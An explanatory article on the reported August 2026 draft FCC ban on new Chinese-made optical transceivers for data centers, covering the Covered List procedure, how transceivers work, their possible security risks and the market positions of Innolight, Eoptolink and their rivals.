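# The Draft US Ban on Chinese-Made Data-Center Devices (August 2026)

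## What was reported in August 2026, and the rules behind it

The draft US ban on Chinese-made data-center devices would stop imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. These small plug-in devices, also called modules, turn electrical signals into light for a fiber cable, and back again. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, is preparing the measure, which Reuters disclosed on 4 August 2026. The FCC has not released a text. The known details come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and the rest is inference from how the FCC has treated other foreign products, such as telecom equipment, drones and routers.

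A data center is a building that houses large numbers of computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. AI data centers depend heavily on the network. Training a large model takes far more computation than a single chip can do, so operators spread the work over thousands of chips, which must continually exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. Optical links are much faster than copper wiring and need less electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. Each fiber needs a transceiver at both ends, and some data centers need millions of transceivers to connect their servers, routers and switches, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026).

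### The reports of 4 August

In the original Reuters story, which appeared the same day in Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said the FCC was working on a measure to bar imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of 2026, and it would take effect on publication. The measure was meant to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US data centers, and to do so before their products became entrenched there. The four sources stressed that the FCC could still modify or shelve it.

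The measure could follow the FCC's recent practice, though this is an inference from earlier cases. Since December 2025, the agency has listed whole classes of foreign-made goods as security risks, regardless of country, and then exempted particular products. If it treated transceivers the same way, it would bar all new foreign-made models and could then exempt suppliers from allied countries.

POLITICO published its own confirmation within hours. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, cited three industry officials who knew of the internal deliberations. Their account was slightly more cautious, saying the administration was "weighing whether to bar" the imports, while Reuters said it was drafting a ban. Both sets of sources are anonymous, so they may overlap. Industry officials also have a motive to publicize a rule they fear, so their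 claims about its possible scope deserve some caution. The plan's existence is much less doubtful, because within weeks Microsoft and several other companies were meeting White House officials to argue against it, which they are unlikely to have done over a rumor.

The POLITICO article is also the better source on the legal route. The three officials said the government's scrutiny could end with transceivers on a list of foreign companies and gear it considers a national security risk, which it has used against the Chinese telecom manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. This is the FCC's Covered List. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group for technology companies, evidently expected this too. On 13 August it wrote to ask the FCC to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the list.

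Some later coverage went further than the Reuters story. A week after it, Martindale (2026) appeared under the headline *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, but the measure had not reached that stage. In US administrative law, an agency proposes a rule by publishing it and inviting comments, and the FCC had done neither. Tom's Hardware wrote of a coming "ruling" against Chinese-made transceivers, and Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* described a ban on "all" of them. Both omitted the word "new", which matters greatly to a company that already buys Chinese modules. DIGITIMES's *US ban on Chinese optical transceiver modules* (2026) stayed closer to the Reuters story, describing restrictions on new modules that the FCC was "reportedly considering".

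Reuters's wording contributed to the confusion. It used "data center devices" in its headline and "data center components" in its first sentence. Both phrases could include servers, switches and much else, but the measure its sources described concerns transceivers. The FCC's measure would apply to what anyone may import, including the private companies that run most large data centers. A separate bill, introduced by a bipartisan group of lawmakers in September 2026, would only stop the federal government from equipping its own sensitive systems with Chinese-made transceivers.

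### Equipment authorization and the Covered List

Most electronic devices need the FCC's approval, known as equipment authorization, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The agency has this power because electronic circuits give off radio energy, by design or as a side effect, and too much of it disturbs radio communication. A device can be approved through certification, in which an approved outside body reviews it, or through the less strict Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), in which the responsible company declares that the device complies.

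For most of its history, the equipment authorization system did not address espionage or sabotage. Until November 2022, the FCC used its authority over electronics only for technical, scientific and engineering purposes, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Bans Untrustworthy Communications Equipment from the U.S. Market* (2022). That changed when the FCC tied equipment authorization to the Covered List, which had begun as a separate instrument.

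The Covered List contains equipment and services that the government considers an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety. The FCC publishes the list under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, but it can add a product only after a qualified national security body finds the product too dangerous. This finding is called a national security determination, and the FCC must act on it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. In 2021 Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which directed the FCC to refuse authorization to listed equipment. The FCC adopted the necessary rules a year later.

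The import ban follows from that refusal. Anyone who applies for certification must attest that the device is not listed equipment, and the certification body may not approve a device that is. The 2022 rules also bar companies from using a self-declaration for listed equipment instead. They ended exemptions for it too, under which some devices need no authorization at all, as the FCC recounted in the background to a later order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). A listed product therefore has no ordinary lawful way into the US market, and importers who bring it in anyway risk fines, cease-and-desist orders and seizure of the goods. Because this requires no new tariff or customs law, the FCC can draft an import ban even though it is a telecommunications regulator.

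The procedure can also move quickly. On 19 August 2026 the FCC (2026) received a new determination on power inverters, which convert direct current into the alternating current of the electricity grid, and it published the amended list the next day. If transceivers go the same way, the first text the public sees may well be the final one. That would fit with Reuters' sources, who expected the measure to take effect as soon as the FCC published it. The lack of a published proposal is therefore weak evidence that the plan has stalled. No determination on transceivers is public so far.

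The Covered List has entries by producer and entries by place of production. Producer entries, the older kind, name companies. The first, in March 2021, were for Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. Place-of-production entries name a class of product made abroad, whoever makes it. The FCC made the first of these in December 2025, for drones and their critical components. It added routers in March 2026, then power inverters and advanced robots in July. None of the place-of-production entries singles out China. Morrison Foerster calls the prohibition "country-agnostic on its face", though observers widely understand it as aimed at Chinese products.

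If the FCC follows the pattern of drones, routers, inverters and robots, it will list transceivers by place of production. Any exemptions would probably be conditional approvals, which the defense department (now officially the Department of War) or the Department of Homeland Security grants for particular products. Applicants must disclose their owners, their suppliers and the origin of their components, and present a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, most companies approved so far have their headquarters or legal seat in the United States or allied countries. A blanket ban with such exemptions could therefore fall mainly on Chinese suppliers without naming any of them. It would also require every other foreign manufacturer to get official permission for new models.

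It is unknown how the FCC would define a Chinese transceiver. The trade publication I-Connect007 listed three possible tests, based on the company's nationality, whether the company is on the Covered List, and where the factory is. A nationality test would cover modules that a Chinese company assembles in Southeast Asia, but not those that an American company assembles in China. A test of whether the factory is in China would do the reverse. Listing all foreign-made transceivers would cover both, leaving each company to seek an exemption. I-Connect007 also noted that nobody knows whether there would be a transition period, and thought it too early to speak of a comprehensive ban.

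### Why older models could stay on sale

An FCC authorization covers a particular model of a device. When the FCC adds a class of products to the Covered List, it stops approving new models in that class, but existing approvals remain in force. Companies may keep importing, marketing and selling the approved models, including units made after the listing. Reuters's phrase "new models" reflects how the list normally works and need not imply a special concession to companies that buy transceivers.

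The limit on changes is stricter than the phrase suggests, however. A new variant of an approved device counts as new and needs its own authorization. *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warned router companies that even changes to an approved model are generally forbidden. The FCC had to waive this rule for drones and routers so that their owners could keep receiving security updates, and it later allowed some hardware changes to routers because parts were running short. A transceiver manufacturer might have the same problem if it wanted to replace a chip in an approved module.

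A ban of this kind would not require data centers to remove Chinese transceivers already in use, because authorization governs the import, marketing and sale of a device. Data centers could also keep buying approved models as spares for as long as manufacturers kept making them. The ban would affect them when they next upgraded. Morrison Foerster advises companies that their main exposure comes from replacing old products with new ones, and that their existing stock is fairly safe.

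The protection for older models is a policy that the FCC can withdraw. In October 2025 the agency adopted an order that created a procedure for limiting earlier authorizations. The procedure lets the FCC block further imports and marketing of an approved product while current owners keep using it. The order took effect on 26 December 2025, according to the official summary in the Federal Register (2025).

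The FCC used that power within months. On 26 June 2026 it barred imports of virtually all equipment from firms that had been on the Covered List since 2024 or earlier, including models it had once approved. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on Chinese technology, described this as closing a loophole, on the ground that older models often have much the same vulnerabilities as the banned newer ones. Firms that already operated the equipment could keep it. The decision also did not affect the approvals for foreign-made routers or for products of the Chinese drone manufacturers DJI and Autel, all of which had been added to the list within the previous year.

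That exception may not last. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to extend the prohibition to military-grade drones it had already authorized. Element, a testing company, advises anyone with stock or supply contracts in the recently listed categories to plan for a similar ban. If the FCC lists transceivers, older models would probably remain on sale at first, but buyers could not count on that lasting for the life of a data center.

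The draft may be narrower than the August reports implied. In October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese transceivers that can carry 3.2 terabits per second, and in November two of Reuters' sources said this threshold was under consideration. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of such modules to ramp up until 2028, or widespread installation until 2029. A ban with that threshold would have little immediate effect on what data centers buy, even if the FCC published it before the end of 2026.

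In the latest news, from mid-November 2026, three people told Reuters that the measure was moving forward despite industry lobbying but could still be shelved if sentiment within the administration changed (AsiaOne, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*, 2026). As of early December, the FCC had published no ban on transceivers.

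## What an optical transceiver does, and whether it is a security risk

The risk of data theft, malware and disruption depends on which parts of a module handle data, which parts run software, and what the module can access once installed.

### From the switch chip to the fiber and back

Data crosses a data center in packets, which network switches pass toward their destination. A switch's main chip reads each packet's address, picks the port it should leave by, and sends its bits there as rapid changes in voltage. The bits travel side by side over several electrical lanes, which are copper tracks on the circuit board. The fastest lanes carry 112 or 224 gigabits (billions of bits) per second, and at those rates copper weakens and blurs the signal. Copper links at top speed often reach only a meter or two, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Can microLED Optical Interconnects Break the High Bandwidth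 Memory and Scale-Up Bottleneck*. Glass fiber carries light much farther with little loss, so operators use optical links for most longer connections. Almost every switch port has a transceiver, and one cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 of them, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

Inside the module, a chip called a digital signal processor first corrects the distortion in the electrical signal, restores its timing and sends out a clean copy. A laser produces a steady beam, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness to match the signal. Fast modules usually use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. Some designs combine the laser and the modulator in one chip, and some short-range modules vary the laser's output directly.

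At the other end of the fiber, a photodetector in a second transceiver turns the light back into a weak electric current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and a signal processor cleans it up before it goes on to the next switch or server. Every transceiver can send and receive at the same time.

A microcontroller, a small general-purpose processor, supervises all this. It keeps the laser at the right temperature and current, sets up the signal processor and reports faults. It runs firmware, the built-in software that operates a device. Signal processors do most of their work in fixed circuits, but modern ones also run firmware that tunes them to the link. The laser, modulator and photodetector run no code.

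Of the two programmable parts, the signal processor handles every bit on the link. The microcontroller normally has no access to this traffic, but it can change the module's settings or turn off the laser.

The microcontroller also connects the module to the switch's software. The switch starts each exchange and the module responds, over a slow pair of wires separate from the data lanes. Fast modules use a standard message format, the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which lets the switch read the module's identity, temperature and light levels, change its settings and load new firmware.

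Many switches also compare the module's identity with a list of approved products and may disable a module that does not match, according to LINK-PP's *SFP Compatibility Guide*. LINK-PP, which sells modules, calls this practice vendor lock-in. This check offers little protection against a hostile supplier, because the switch relies on the identity the module provides.

### Speed grades and co-packaged optics

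Manufacturers grade modules by how much data they carry in each direction. A 400G module carries 400 gigabits per second, an 800G module carries 800, and a 1.6T module carries 1,600 (1.6 terabits). A typical 800G module has eight lanes of 100 gigabits each, and a typical 1.6T module has eight lanes of 200. The higher lane speeds given above include extra bits for correcting errors. Less dense clusters can use 100G and 400G modules, according to Counterpoint Research, but McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* says AI data center operators increasingly need 800G, 1.6T or more.

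The next grade is 3.2T, the threshold officials were reportedly considering for the ban. Morgan Stanley and Cignal AI, a research firm that tracks the optical components market, both expect these modules to enter production in 2028.

As speeds rise, even the short copper path between the switch chip and the module becomes a problem. Co-packaged optics shorten it by moving the parts that convert the signal onto the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels a few millimeters, so it needs less correction and power. Near-packaged optics are a compromise that puts the optical parts on the circuit board beside the chip's package. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) describes the two designs as competing for the fastest links.

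The main drawback of co-packaged optics is maintenance. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in moments, but a fault in co-packaged optics may mean replacing a much larger part of the switch. Lasers are among the parts most likely to fail and work poorly in heat, so many designs keep them in a separate plug-in light source.

Co-packaging would also change the security question. The company that builds the switch would choose the optical parts, and the operator could no longer buy them separately from another supplier. The plug-in light source would supply only a steady beam that carries no data, so a hostile manufacturer could make it fail but could not use it to read traffic. Even so, Cignal AI expects a ban on new designs to cover such light sources if they are assembled in China.

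### The case for concern, and the evidence so far

Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that "transceivers definitely pose a risk", as Tom's Hardware reported. He wanted the supply chain to be secure "from the get-go" as data-center construction accelerates. This is a reason to act early, but it does not explain how a transceiver could do harm.

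David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, went further in comments to the FCC. They named optical transceivers among the electronic parts that can sit inside larger systems without users knowing they are there or who made them. Without restrictions on such parts, they wrote, Americans and their critical infrastructure would be "vulnerable to remote access, data collection, and exploitation". They considered the risks especially serious in data centers.

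Chris McGuire, who also named transceivers, argued that each such part "executes its own firmware beneath the device's operating system", where a compromise is more powerful, lasts longer and is harder to detect. McGuire added that anyone in the design or manufacturing chain could introduce the defect, not only the company that assembles the product.

The FCC quoted these comments with approval in July 2026, when it restricted "logic-bearing hardware components", its term for physical parts that process data digitally. It added that such parts can accept firmware updates and activate dormant code, and that antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to find malicious circuits. But both the restriction and the quoted comments concerned parts made by companies already on the Covered List, such as Huawei. The FCC declined to extend the restriction to every company under a foreign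 adversary's jurisdiction, partly because it had received little evidence for doing so. A ban on all new Chinese transceivers would go well beyond what the FCC found justified in July.

Even a manufacturer with purely commercial aims might have to cooperate with Chinese intelligence, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work. Tampering with network equipment also has a precedent. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a paper on hardware tampering, recalls the allegations, based on Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the US National Security Agency intercepted equipment in shipment to install backdoors. Those allegations concerned equipment other than optical transceivers, including Cisco routers. A ban based on origin would not prevent this kind of tampering, since a product from a trusted factory can also be intercepted on its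 way to the customer.

There is no publicly documented case of a compromised Chinese transceiver. To show how a compromised chip can endanger a whole device, the FCC cited research on hardware tampering in general, along with flaws in phone modems and in a management system built into Intel processors, but none of these examples is a transceiver. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) complained that Washington had offered no evidence of a threat. The newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest, but the public record supports it on this point. Schuman's *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (2026) reported that analysts and consultants considered the concern valid, though "hypothetical at the moment".

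The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because a well-hidden modification might escape notice for years and governments may hold evidence they have not released. But very large numbers of these modules are in use, and their buyers include some of the world's most technically capable companies. If an attacker tampered with every unit, those buyers would have many chances to find it. Altering only a few would be less likely to be discovered, but the attacker would have to know which modules were going to which customer.

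On the day of the Reuters report, Cignal AI concluded that "there is no bona fide security risk." It argued that a transceiver, unlike the telecom equipment Huawei supplied, has no management connection to the outside world. The operator manages it through the switch, which is not Chinese. The module also cannot store or analyze the traffic, which is often encrypted. These points are strong arguments against a risk of data theft, but weaker ones against malware and very weak ones against disruption.

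### Stealing data

A module is a good place to spy from because all the traffic on its link passes through it. The volume of traffic makes this difficult, since an 800G module can handle 100 gigabytes per second in each direction and can store no more than an instant of that. To capture anything useful, the module would have to identify valuable data as it passed through, which standard modules are not designed to do.

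Cignal AI's description fits standard products, but a specially built module in the same housing could do more. *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype transceiver containing a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed after manufacture. It is meant to filter packets, label them and gather statistics as they pass, so that operators can add functions to old switches. With a test program that translates network addresses, the complete design used about 16% of the chip's main logic, leaving plenty for other tasks. The design also includes a control interface that an administrator can reach over the network. Commercial modules with small processors or reprogrammable chips already exist, though the researchers knew of none that did more than fixed tasks.

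However, the prototype is far from capable of spying on traffic in an AI cluster. It uses SFP+, an older format that carries about 10 gigabits per second, one-eightieth of the traffic in an 800G module. Its reprogrammable chip has 13.3 megabits of memory, which traffic at 800 gigabits per second would fill in about 17 millionths of a second. A hostile supplier would have to fit much more capable electronics into a small housing already packed with hot parts. An engineer who opened or X-rayed the module might well notice an extra chip.

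The function would be harder to detect if it were hidden inside the signal processor. But many Chinese modules use signal processors designed by American companies such as Marvell, so the Chinese assembler would have to replace that chip with a convincing copy or corrupt its firmware.

The stolen data would also need a way out. *Reflecthernet* (May 2026) demonstrated one with an implant hidden in a plain-looking copper network cable. In an office, a receiver 3 meters away recovered nearly all the traffic by radio, but someone had to be in or near the room, and the link was 8,000 times slower than an 800G module. A hostile module might instead hide the data in ordinary network traffic, where the operator's firewalls and traffic monitoring would have a chance to stop it.

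Encryption is the strongest defense. Cignal AI says that hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, often specify MACsec, a standard that encrypts data on the link between two neighboring devices. If the switch does the encrypting, the data is already encrypted when it reaches the module, and the key stays in the switch. A hostile module could still see how much traffic passed and when, but it could not read the contents or insert packets that the next switch would accept.

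Encryption also protects against people who tap the fiber itself. Such a tap typically leaves no sign that anyone is listening, according to *Data Siphoning Through Advanced Persistent Transmission Attacks At The Physical Layer* (2026). An operator worried about taps therefore has a reason to encrypt regardless of who made the modules.

Cignal AI's phrase "in many cases" implies that some links are not encrypted, though it is unclear how many. The semiconductor blog irrationalanalysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban* makes the stronger claim that all data is encrypted before it reaches the module, but gives no evidence. Operators may leave encryption off between machines in the same hall to avoid cost or delay.

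The FCC also warned that a compromised part can undermine encryption. That is a serious concern for a chip that holds the keys or does the encrypting, but it would apply to a transceiver only if the operator used the module for one of those tasks. For ordinary modules on encrypted links, data theft is the least convincing of the three harms.

### Installing malware

A hostile supplier could fairly easily put malicious firmware in the module, either at the factory or in a later update, since suppliers normally write the firmware. It would be harder to get from the module into the switch, and from there into the servers that hold valuable data.

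The management interface gives a malicious module no obvious way to attack the switch. The switch can load firmware into the module, but the module has no ordinary way to load software into the switch. An attack would have to exploit a flaw in how the switch handles the data it reads from the module. Such flaws are possible, because any program that reads outside data can contain mistakes, but the supplier would need to find one in another company's equipment and keep the attack working as that company issued updates. irrationalanalysis argues that attacking through CMIS would require an extreme security failure by the operator. "Extreme" is probably too strong if an undiscovered software flaw would be enough, but the post is right that a module cannot simply install programs on a switch.

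McGuire's argument about firmware beneath the operating system is weaker for transceivers than for some other parts. A processor that controls how a computer starts up runs beneath the operating system and can tamper with it. A transceiver's microcontroller is outside that layer and is connected by a narrow management link.

*Module Firmware*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalog of attack methods kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, warns that add-on hardware often has separate firmware with weaker checks, which can give an attacker lasting access to other devices. The entry is about industrial control systems, and its main example is an Ethernet card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Such a card, too, usually has much closer access to its host than a transceiver does.

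Equipment with its own network connection is a more tempting target than an ordinary plug-in transceiver. Internet providers use optical line terminals to connect customers' fiber lines, and the security firm Quarkslab found flaws in terminals made by the Chinese vendor VSOL. The flaws let an attacker run commands on the equipment without logging in. They appear to be programming errors, and Quarkslab's findings are not evidence of deliberate sabotage. Unlike an ordinary plug-in transceiver, the terminals have complex management software that others can reach over a network.

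Standard advice on securing a supply chain helps only in part. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, recommends firmware signed by a verified party, vendor audits, tamper-evident packaging and attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically what software it is running. But a digital signature shows only that firmware came from the supplier and hasn't been altered since, so malicious firmware from the supplier itself would also have a valid signature.

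Operators therefore need their own control over updates. They can refuse automatic updates, test each version on a few modules and allow changes only through the switch. They also need to keep the switch's software up to date and treat whatever a module reports as untrusted. No connecting device, even a malicious one, should be able to disrupt an optical network. That is the goal of *Security Testing of Optical Networking Equipment*, a project at the Swedish university KTH. The project treats testing as the first line of defense because the nodes of such networks are complex software systems that inevitably contain bugs.

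Malware is a more credible danger than theft of encrypted data, because encryption does not fix a flaw in the management software. But a malware attack would require a second weakness, in equipment that the transceiver's supplier did not make.

### Disrupting service

A module can disrupt a network by failing, without interpreting the traffic, sending anything out or breaking into the switch. Its firmware already controls the laser, so malicious code could turn the laser off or make the link unreliable. The supplier would also need a way to time the failure, and hidden code could wait for a condition without any outside connection. The FCC warned in July that compromised logic could go undiscovered for years before it was triggered.

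The FCC also cited a real attack, in which malware called AcidRain wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022. The attackers broke into the satellite operator's management network and sent destructive commands from there, without relying on a dishonest manufacturer. The attack shows how much damage can result when many small devices fail at once, but it is weak evidence about how likely a supplier is to sabotage its devices.

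Cignal AI's reply is weakest against this harm. Encryption hides the contents of a message but doesn't prevent the laser from shutting off. Without an outside management connection, it is harder to send the module a command, but the module could still fail if the supplier programmed it to in advance. It wouldn't need to store or analyze data to do so.

Transceiver modules break regularly, and operators cope by keeping spares and routing traffic around dead links. It would be more serious if thousands of modules of the same type failed at once. That could halt the training of a large AI model even if every chip was undamaged. Spares of the same type might not help, because they could have the same hidden code.

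Inspection can help, but testing a sample of new modules may not reveal dormant code. Operators can also watch for unusual behavior. *SerIOS* (2023), a paper on malicious hardware in systems that combine electronics and optics, proposes measuring optical power at the output to detect interference with a channel. It argues that most methods for purely electronic chips would miss attacks on the optical side.

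In a data center, the module at the far end of the fiber can provide a similar check because it measures the light it receives. Its reading is more trustworthy if the two modules come from different suppliers. Such monitoring could help an operator find a faulty or hostile module, though it might give no warning before a sudden shutdown.

An operator's best protection is to buy from several manufacturers, spread their modules across parallel links and introduce firmware updates gradually, so that it is less likely to lose everything at once. This also guards against accidents, such as a faulty update. Buying from several manufacturers helps only if their modules do not share the same firmware or chips, and only if the operator has suitable suppliers to choose from. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed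 transceivers in American data centers.

Those suppliers have a strong commercial reason not to sabotage their products. The leading Chinese manufacturers earn more than 90% of their revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules overseas, mainly from US hyperscalers, according to Counterpoint Research. Sabotage would probably end that business permanently. A supplier or government would have little reason to risk it in normal times, but might accept the loss in a war or a severe crisis. The danger is therefore a rare event that could have very large effects, which makes its probability hard to estimate.

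The Foundation for American Innovation argues that dependence on China is a risk even if the devices contain no malicious code. As the main supplier, China could gain leverage by withholding modules or spare parts. Existing links would keep working, but repairs and new construction would become harder. Inspections and technical defenses such as encryption would not protect against this.

Cignal AI's reply thus does least to rule out the risk of disruption, including the withholding of supplies. Disruption also best explains the reported 3.2-terabit threshold. A 3.2T module should contain the same kinds of programmable parts as a 1.6T module, and its traffic would be even harder to analyze, so the threshold makes little sense as a defense against spying. But data centers do not yet depend on 3.2T modules, and a ban could keep them from becoming dependent on Chinese ones.

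## The Chinese suppliers and their rivals

Innolight and Eoptolink, the main suppliers of fast modules to American data centers, sell nearly all their modules outside mainland China. Both have grown very quickly during the AI boom.

### Zhongji Innolight

Innolight is the world's largest supplier of data-center transceivers. Liu Sheng, an engineer with a doctorate from Georgia Tech, founded it in 2008 after working for several American optics companies. Innolight tried and failed to list on Nasdaq in 2015, then merged in 2017 with Zhongji Equipment, a Shandong company whose original business was washing-machine motors, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). An investment fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought a stake in Innolight in 2016, but Alphabet no longer holds one.

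Zhongji Innolight makes modules from 10G to 1.6T, which bring in 99% of its revenue. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41.8 billion yuan (about $6 billion), nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The share from outside mainland China was 94.8%, up from the 87% that the Foundation for American Innovation gives for 2024.

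Some of those foreign sales are outside the United States, which accounted for 61.7% of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Chinese business magazine Caixin cited in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. The Wire China reported that Innolight's customers include Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and Huawei. Its five largest customers provide three-quarters of its revenue, so losing even one or two of them would hurt its business.

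Innolight has factories in mainland China (Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu), Taiwan and Thailand. It plans to spend $700 million on another in Vietnam. Its subsidiary TeraHop handles research and sales for overseas markets. Modules for American customers often go through final assembly and testing in Southeast Asia, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). A ban based on factory location might therefore miss much of what Innolight sells in the United States. Counterpoint expects that a ban based on the supplier's nationality would push Chinese suppliers to restructure or form joint ventures.

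On 30 July 2026, five days before the Reuters story, Innolight listed its shares in Hong Kong and raised about $6.7 billion after costs. It plans to spend 30% of the money on production capacity by the end of 2029 and 35% on research. It is already developing 3.2T modules, so even a ban limited to that speed would affect its next generation of products.

### Eoptolink and the smaller Chinese makers

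Eoptolink, a Chengdu company also founded in 2008, sells modules from 100G to 1.6T, according to Bamboo Works' *Optical communications leader Eoptolink plans Hong Kong listing*. Its customers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, The Next Web (2026) reported when the company filed for its own Hong Kong listing in July.

Eoptolink's revenue almost tripled in 2025, to 24.8 billion yuan ($3.7 billion). Overseas sales made up 96% of this, according to Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation gives a figure of 78% for 2024. Eoptolink has opened the second phase of a plant in Thailand. According to The Next Web's *Eoptolink files for Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $5bn*, it bought the American firm Alpine Optoelectronics in 2022, which gave it a start in silicon photonics, a technique for building optical parts into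 silicon chips.

Counterpoint's total for Chinese manufacturers also includes Accelink and Source Photonics. In an analysis published by I-Connect007, the research firm TrendForce also names Cambridge Industries Group (CIG) as an exporter to North America. Huagong Tech, in Wuhan, aims to ship 13 to 15 million AI modules in 2026. Like the two leaders, it has factories abroad, and it has been adding capacity in Thailand, Vietnam, Hungary and South Korea, according to China Daily.

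### What the market figures measure

Published estimates of the Chinese share range from 56% to about two-thirds, mainly because they measure different things. The main source besides Counterpoint and TrendForce is the research firm LightCounting, whose figures appear in The Next Web and in The Manila Times' *From optical modules to chips* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Whose share | Share | Source |
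|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from data-center transceivers | All Chinese makers | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Number of modules | All Chinese makers | Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 | All Chinese makers | About 56% | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
| The same capacity | Innolight, Eoptolink and CIG | About 46% | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
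| The global module market | The seven Chinese firms in the top ten | Over 60% | LightCounting, in The Manila Times |
| The market for modules of 800G and above | Innolight and Eoptolink | Over 60% | LightCounting, in The Next Web |

Counterpoint's two figures imply that Chinese makers earn about a quarter less per module than their rivals. They may charge less for the same product, but they also supply Chinese cloud companies. US export controls on AI chips limit those companies to less dense clusters with slower, cheaper modules.

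TrendForce's 56% is a share of manufacturing capacity, which can differ from the share of sales. It is also an estimate for 2026, while Counterpoint's revenue shares are for 2025. The headline of Martindale's article mistakenly called the 56% China's "global market share", although the summary below it described the figure as manufacturing capacity.

Counterpoint estimates that Innolight had about 27% of data-center transceiver revenue in 2025. Coherent, an American company, was second with about 17%, and Eoptolink was third. Innolight and Eoptolink, the two Chinese leaders, therefore had less than 44% between them, and smaller Chinese makers had at least 16%. The leaders' share is much higher among the fast modules that AI clusters need. The Manila Times reports, without giving a source, that Innolight had over 40% of the 800G market in 2025 and between 50% and 70% of the 1.6T market.

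Innolight's share also depends on which market is measured. Yicai Global's *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing* puts it at 28% of high-speed data-center transceivers, close to Counterpoint's figure, but only 21% of the broader optical interconnect market.

These estimates all group manufacturers by nationality, not by where their factories are, so a module that Innolight assembles in Thailand presumably counts as Chinese. The estimates are also global, and the Chinese share of the modules in American data centers could be higher or lower. They are good evidence that the United States would struggle to replace its Chinese suppliers quickly, but they cannot show how many modules a particular ban would cover.

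### Coherent, Lumentum and the other rivals

The best-placed American manufacturers are Coherent, Lumentum and the smaller Applied Optoelectronics. Lumentum has only about 6% of revenue from finished modules but is a much more important supplier of lasers. Counterpoint expects all three companies to gain sales and pricing power in the long term if the United States restricts Chinese modules.

If Chinese companies have 60% of the revenue and Coherent and Lumentum have 23%, about 17% is left for everyone else, including Applied Optoelectronics and manufacturers in Taiwan, Japan and Southeast Asia. Japan is also an important source of parts, since Mitsubishi Electric sells lasers to module makers.

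*US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* (Liu, 2026) predicts that the restrictions will bring new orders to companies outside China. TrendForce also thinks American operators will gradually turn to contract manufacturers (companies that assemble products for others) outside China. However, Chinese suppliers own some of the capacity in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, so a list of factories by country would overstate how much production is free of Chinese ownership.

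Counterpoint judges that Western competitors could not take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. It says Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but not enough cleanrooms, automated packaging equipment or experience producing at that scale with few defects. Assembly is difficult because a 1.6T module's optical parts must be aligned to within nanometers, in a small housing that must also shed a lot of heat.

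A competitor with a finished factory would still need time to win customers' approval for its modules. Innolight says that a new supplier usually has to pass a certification process and a site inspection, after which the customer certifies each product separately. A sudden ban would probably raise prices for data-center builders and delay the opening of new data centers.

Coherent and Lumentum would need to make more than three and a half times as much as they do now to replace all Chinese production by themselves, even if demand stopped growing. No plausible US ban would require that, because buyers in China and other countries could keep buying from Chinese suppliers, and Americans could probably keep buying older models. But the gap is large enough to make Counterpoint's judgment credible for a broad ban.

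Production can grow fast. Innolight's workforce grew by 43% in the first half of 2026, to 16,659. But Innolight was expanding a process it had already mastered, and some of its revenue growth came from a shift toward faster modules. A less experienced competitor might take longer to expand.

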